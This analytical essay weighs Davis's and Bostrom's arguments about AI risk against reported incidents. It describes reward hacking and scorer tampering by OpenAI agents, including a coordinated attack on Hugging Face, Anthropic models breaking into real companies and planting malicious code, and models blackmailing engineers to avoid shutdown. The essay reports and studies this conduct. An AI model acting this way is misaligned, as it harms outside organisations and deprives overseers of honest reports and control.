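The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon ask whether the case for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis needs the word to mean only skill at reaching whatever goal one has. The prediction that machines will surpass and overpower us seems to need the general intelligence that people have, which includes the ability to think about whether their goals are worth pursuing. If so, a machine intelligent enough to overpower us could also question a goal such as making paperclips.

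This resembles step 1, the claim that a machine needs common sense to take over. But Bostrom chose the narrow sense deliberately, to predict what machines would do, and he warned that a system could fall short of full rationality and still be very powerful. Planning, persuasion and engineering might be enough to defeat us. A machine might also reflect on its goals at length and approve of them, as people often do.

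### Barnett and the usable standard

AI development since 2015 has raised a more practical difficulty for Bensinger's argument. Barnett's 2023 essay focused on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released that year. GPT-4 was already good at telling outcomes that people value from outcomes they don't. Giving a machine a usable standard for making this distinction is called the value identification problem, and MIRI's researchers had expected it to be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI.

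Barnett argued that GPT-4 would tell people whether an outcome was good or bad when they asked, about as reliably as an average person. This goes beyond understanding, since a machine that merely understands us might lie about what it knows or keep quiet. Developers could therefore have something like a working model of human judgement before anyone built a superintelligence, and could use it in setting the superintelligence's goal. Barnett did not say that GPT-4 cared about human values. Nor did he say that MIRI had expected machines to misunderstand them, a reading that Yudkowsky has also rejected.

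That removes a large part of the seed AI problem. The programmers in Bensinger's account had to define what people want in code, without a system that already understood it, while those in Barnett's can ask the model. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict language ability like GPT-4's so early, and he called this an update to some of their models of AI. Barnett seems to be right on the historical question.

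MIRI's researchers reply that most of the difficulty was always in getting a machine to pursue any chosen goal. Barnett's proposal does not solve that problem. Using the standard is also dangerous, because a model that judges ordinary cases as well as an average person will still make mistakes, and a powerful machine searching for the highest-scoring option is quite likely to find one. For example, the model might correctly judge a million ordinary ways of making people happy but misjudge one bizarre way, and the machine would choose that one.

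### When understanding arrives

In late 2025 people were still arguing online about Bostrom's remark that the AI may understand what we mean. One side said he seemed to assume that the programmers would have used a good representation of happiness if they had had one when they set the goal. They concluded that he must have expected machines to acquire one only after it was too late to change their goals, and said language models had shown otherwise. Their critics answered that Bostrom had plainly said the machine would understand, and that nobody knows how to take a concept out of a trained network and make it the goal of another system.

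The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Those who thought Bostrom was mistaken believed the problem had gone from impossible to tricky, but they did not think that simply training a machine on a model's judgements would work. Their critics did not deny that today's models have a fair idea of what happiness is.

People still disagree about when a machine would come to understand us and what training would do with that understanding. Developers now train a language model on human writing first and teach it to act as an assistant afterwards, so it understands a great deal before it has anything much like a goal. This order is far better for Davis's argument than the one Bensinger assumed. But the model also understands many things besides what we want, including what will please the person marking its answers. In training, trying to do what we want and trying to please that person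 nearly always lead to the same behaviour, so a machine could end up pursuing either one while understanding both very well.

*AI's goals may not match ours*, an introductory article on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, warns against settling the matter by looking at how helpful today's assistants are. Companies mostly manage to stop their models from producing slurs or advice on hiding a corpse. But a machine so clever that we couldn't check its work would have to hold the right values in circumstances nothing like its training. It might fail because it had only pretended to hold them, as in Bostrom's story, or because it had wanted something slightly different all along, without any deceit, as in Soares's.

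Obedience in a weak system is fairly poor evidence that a strong one will obey. It is still some evidence, particularly when the weak system could have got away with disobeying. Disobedience may be stronger evidence, because a weak system that already knows what its users mean and does something else has failed in the easier case, when people can still check its work and switch it off.

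## Whether AI systems that understand their instructions follow them

When an AI system does something its user didn't want, the act alone rarely shows why. Suppose a cleaner who was told to clear a desk throws away a box of old letters. He may have misread the request and thought it included the letters. He may have known the owner wanted to keep them and thrown them away anyway to get home early. Or he may have understood the request but been mistaken about the situation, because he was in the wrong flat.

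Davis's argument is mainly about AI systems misreading their instructions, which common sense should prevent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry more about systems that understand their instructions and knowingly depart from them. Mistakes about the situation also count somewhat against Davis, since a machine with common sense should notice that it is in the wrong flat, unless the clues are poor. In TheAgentCompany, the office agent with the Word document misread its instructions, but the agent that renamed a user can't be assigned to any one of these categories.

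### Ordinary requests

Most of the time, current models seem to do what people mean. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a study of reward hacking, or scoring well on a test without doing the task the testers intended. On a broad set of software tasks, METR caught OpenAI's model o3 cheating in 8 of 1,087 runs, which is less than 1 per cent. This is only an indirect measure of how well o3 followed people's intentions, because METR may have missed some cheating and o3 could misread a request without cheating. But a machine that takes any route to a high score, like the ones in the disaster stories, should have cheated far more often.

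Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but he remained very worried about later ones.

OpenAI's stated aim is for its models to follow people's intentions. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Davis would presumably approve of this aim, which is written in English, whereas Bensinger had assumed that programmers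 would have to express it in code.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and found the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. So OpenAI already had roughly the same aim when its agents misbehaved badly in the summer of 2026. The company also said that its current models do not yet fully meet the new version's standards, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story.

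### Cheating on tests

In METR's 2025 study, o3 cheated much more often on a smaller set of hard research tasks, where it could see the code that scored its work. METR caught it in 39 of 128 runs, or 30 per cent. In one run, it was supposed to write a fast program for a calculation, but instead it found the answer that the scoring code had already worked out and handed that in.

METR contrasted this with an older program that had learned to play a boat-racing game and went round in circles collecting points. That program had no idea what a race was, so it can't have known that it was cheating, but o3 seems to have known. When METR asked it ten times whether what it had done fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time. The question may have prompted a thought that o3 didn't have while it was cheating. But models also reject this sort of cheating when asked about it in general,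 so ignorance is a poor explanation. As far as questioning can establish, o3 knowingly departed from what the user wanted rather than misunderstanding it.

A year later METR (2026) reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Little of METR's evidence came from staged demonstrations. An agent that pretends to have finished must know that it hasn't, so in the deceptive cases the agent knowingly departed from its instructions. It is harder to tell whether the overreaching agents did too, because that depends on what each one thought it was allowed to do. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants investigators to establish the "motives" behind the worst of them and how training produced those motives.

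### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately began helping each other to cheat. Most or all of them were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

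The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted the solutions to particular tasks, or access that they could share. The agents worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate, but the investigators concluded that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The agents disguised their cheating, so they knew they were departing from their instructions. They also wrongly feared that the scorer would fail them if their cheating was obvious. That mistake helps explain why they went as far as they did, but not why they cheated in the first place.

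Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for what they called the "collective", which fits badly with the idea that each agent cared only about its own task. They may have thought they had nothing left to lose, but nobody had asked them to help the others. The investigation can't show how far this behaviour extended, because it covered almost nothing outside a single week, and OpenAI itself says agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

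### Anthropic's four break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. When Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, it suggested that the models had simply believed their targets were part of the exercise. By September it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

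Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to misreading its instructions. Its target shared a name with the fictional target in the exercise. The model recognised that the target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so it did respond to what it thought people had permitted. Still, most human testers would have asked before attacking a real company, and Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption.

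An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and came to the convenient but mistaken conclusion that it was inside a complete replica. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to a separate copy of the model, the copy judged that 66 per cent of it pointed to the real internet, compared with 31 per cent for the original. The original eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed events from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

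Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. It put malicious code into a public software library, from which 15 outside systems installed it, and repeatedly said that this was all a simulation. Separate copies of the model judged that 79 per cent of the evidence it had seen pointed to real systems. Anthropic replayed the episode and paused it to ask the model about real-world effects. Near the point where it had settled on its plan, the model usually admitted that there might be some, but it did so much less often later in the replay. Stronger hints that the internet was real made no clear difference to what it did. Telling it outright that the internet was real always stopped it from carrying out the original plan, but in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

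So Mythos 5 seems to have had enough doubt that a careful agent would have stopped, but perhaps not enough for us to say that it knew. People also act despite this kind of doubt, for example when they avoid counting their drinks at a party and then drive home. The case falls somewhere between knowingly departing from instructions and misunderstanding the situation, and Anthropic's evidence doesn't show which it is closer to.

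In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic had not yet studied this incident as closely, so it can't be classified either. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious as these four.

### Building in moral rules

Davis told AI Impacts that "you can incorporate moral rules into your robots" when it becomes necessary. Anthropic has since tried something like it. In earlier experiments, its researchers had put models into fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. One model reasoned that its goal was to serve American interests and that it couldn't do so once decommissioned, which is the same reasoning as in Russell's coffee robot example. The model also wrote that its plan could be considered blackmail, so it seems to have knowingly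 departed from what its makers wanted.

But Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories do. If so, it partly misunderstood the situation, and the case isn't a clear example of an AI understanding its instructions but not following them.

Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways of preventing this. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. This is a problem for the idea of building in rules, because examples of good behaviour reduced misconduct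 much less when they didn't include the reasons for it.

The most effective training data looked quite unlike the tests. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This worked as well as the best training on test-like dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on a separate, broader assessment. In another experiment, training on stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about Anthropic's constitution, its written account of how Claude should act and why, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Davis had wanted an AI to learn from the biographies of admirable people, and that idea looks better in light of these results than it did in 2014.

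Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged that. Anthropic had used the methods on every released model since Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company, came later.

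In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in good behaviour, after first training each on documents about a different statement of values. The models could end up with different values. What a model learns from examples of good behaviour can therefore depend on what it learned beforehand, and an engineer who checks only the behaviour shown in those examples may not notice the difference.

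Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from inside Anthropic, not the result of one experiment, but it fits the record of Sonnet 4.5. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives some grounds for more optimism. They had AI agents devise training to fix ten known failures, including deception and flattery, and the best fixes also worked on tests that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and nobody had thought to test for what Mythos 5 did.

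Davis was right that engineers can give a machine something like a moral sense, and they have done so without solving ethics. But he was too optimistic about how reliably that sense would govern what the machine does.

### Have AI systems turned to purposes of their own?

Davis would reconsider if some types of AI system "inherently turned" to malevolence or to their own purposes. There is now some evidence on whether any do.

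None of these investigations found malevolence. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the tasks it had set them. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. Anthropic also tested the research model that had broken into outside systems by replaying the moment its original target disappeared and offering it a way to end the task without penalty. The model took the offer every time, which an agent with a hidden ambition would have had less reason to do.

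Bad engineering also played a large part, as Davis had expected. Anthropic had connected its models to the internet by mistake, and it thinks none of its four incidents would have happened without that mistake. The agent that started the OpenAI agents' message board had concluded that it couldn't complete its task honestly. Careless pursuit of a task therefore explains these incidents better than alien goals do.

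The explanation is weaker for the OpenAI agents. Nobody at OpenAI wanted them to fool the scorer, so a high score by any means was in a sense their own purpose, and the agents that gave up their runs for the collective had moved even further from what they were assigned. But "inherently" is a strong word. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Behaviour that varies this much between similar models probably comes more from their training than from anything inherent in such systems. On the evidence so far, Davis's condition has not been met, though the OpenAI case comes closer than he would have expected.

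His condition also doesn't cover all of the danger he was discussing. Bostrom's paperclip maker isn't malevolent and pursues the purpose its designers gave it, so it would meet Davis's condition even while destroying the world.

The test will also become harder to apply. Investigators in both cases relied heavily on the reasoning that models write down as they work. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
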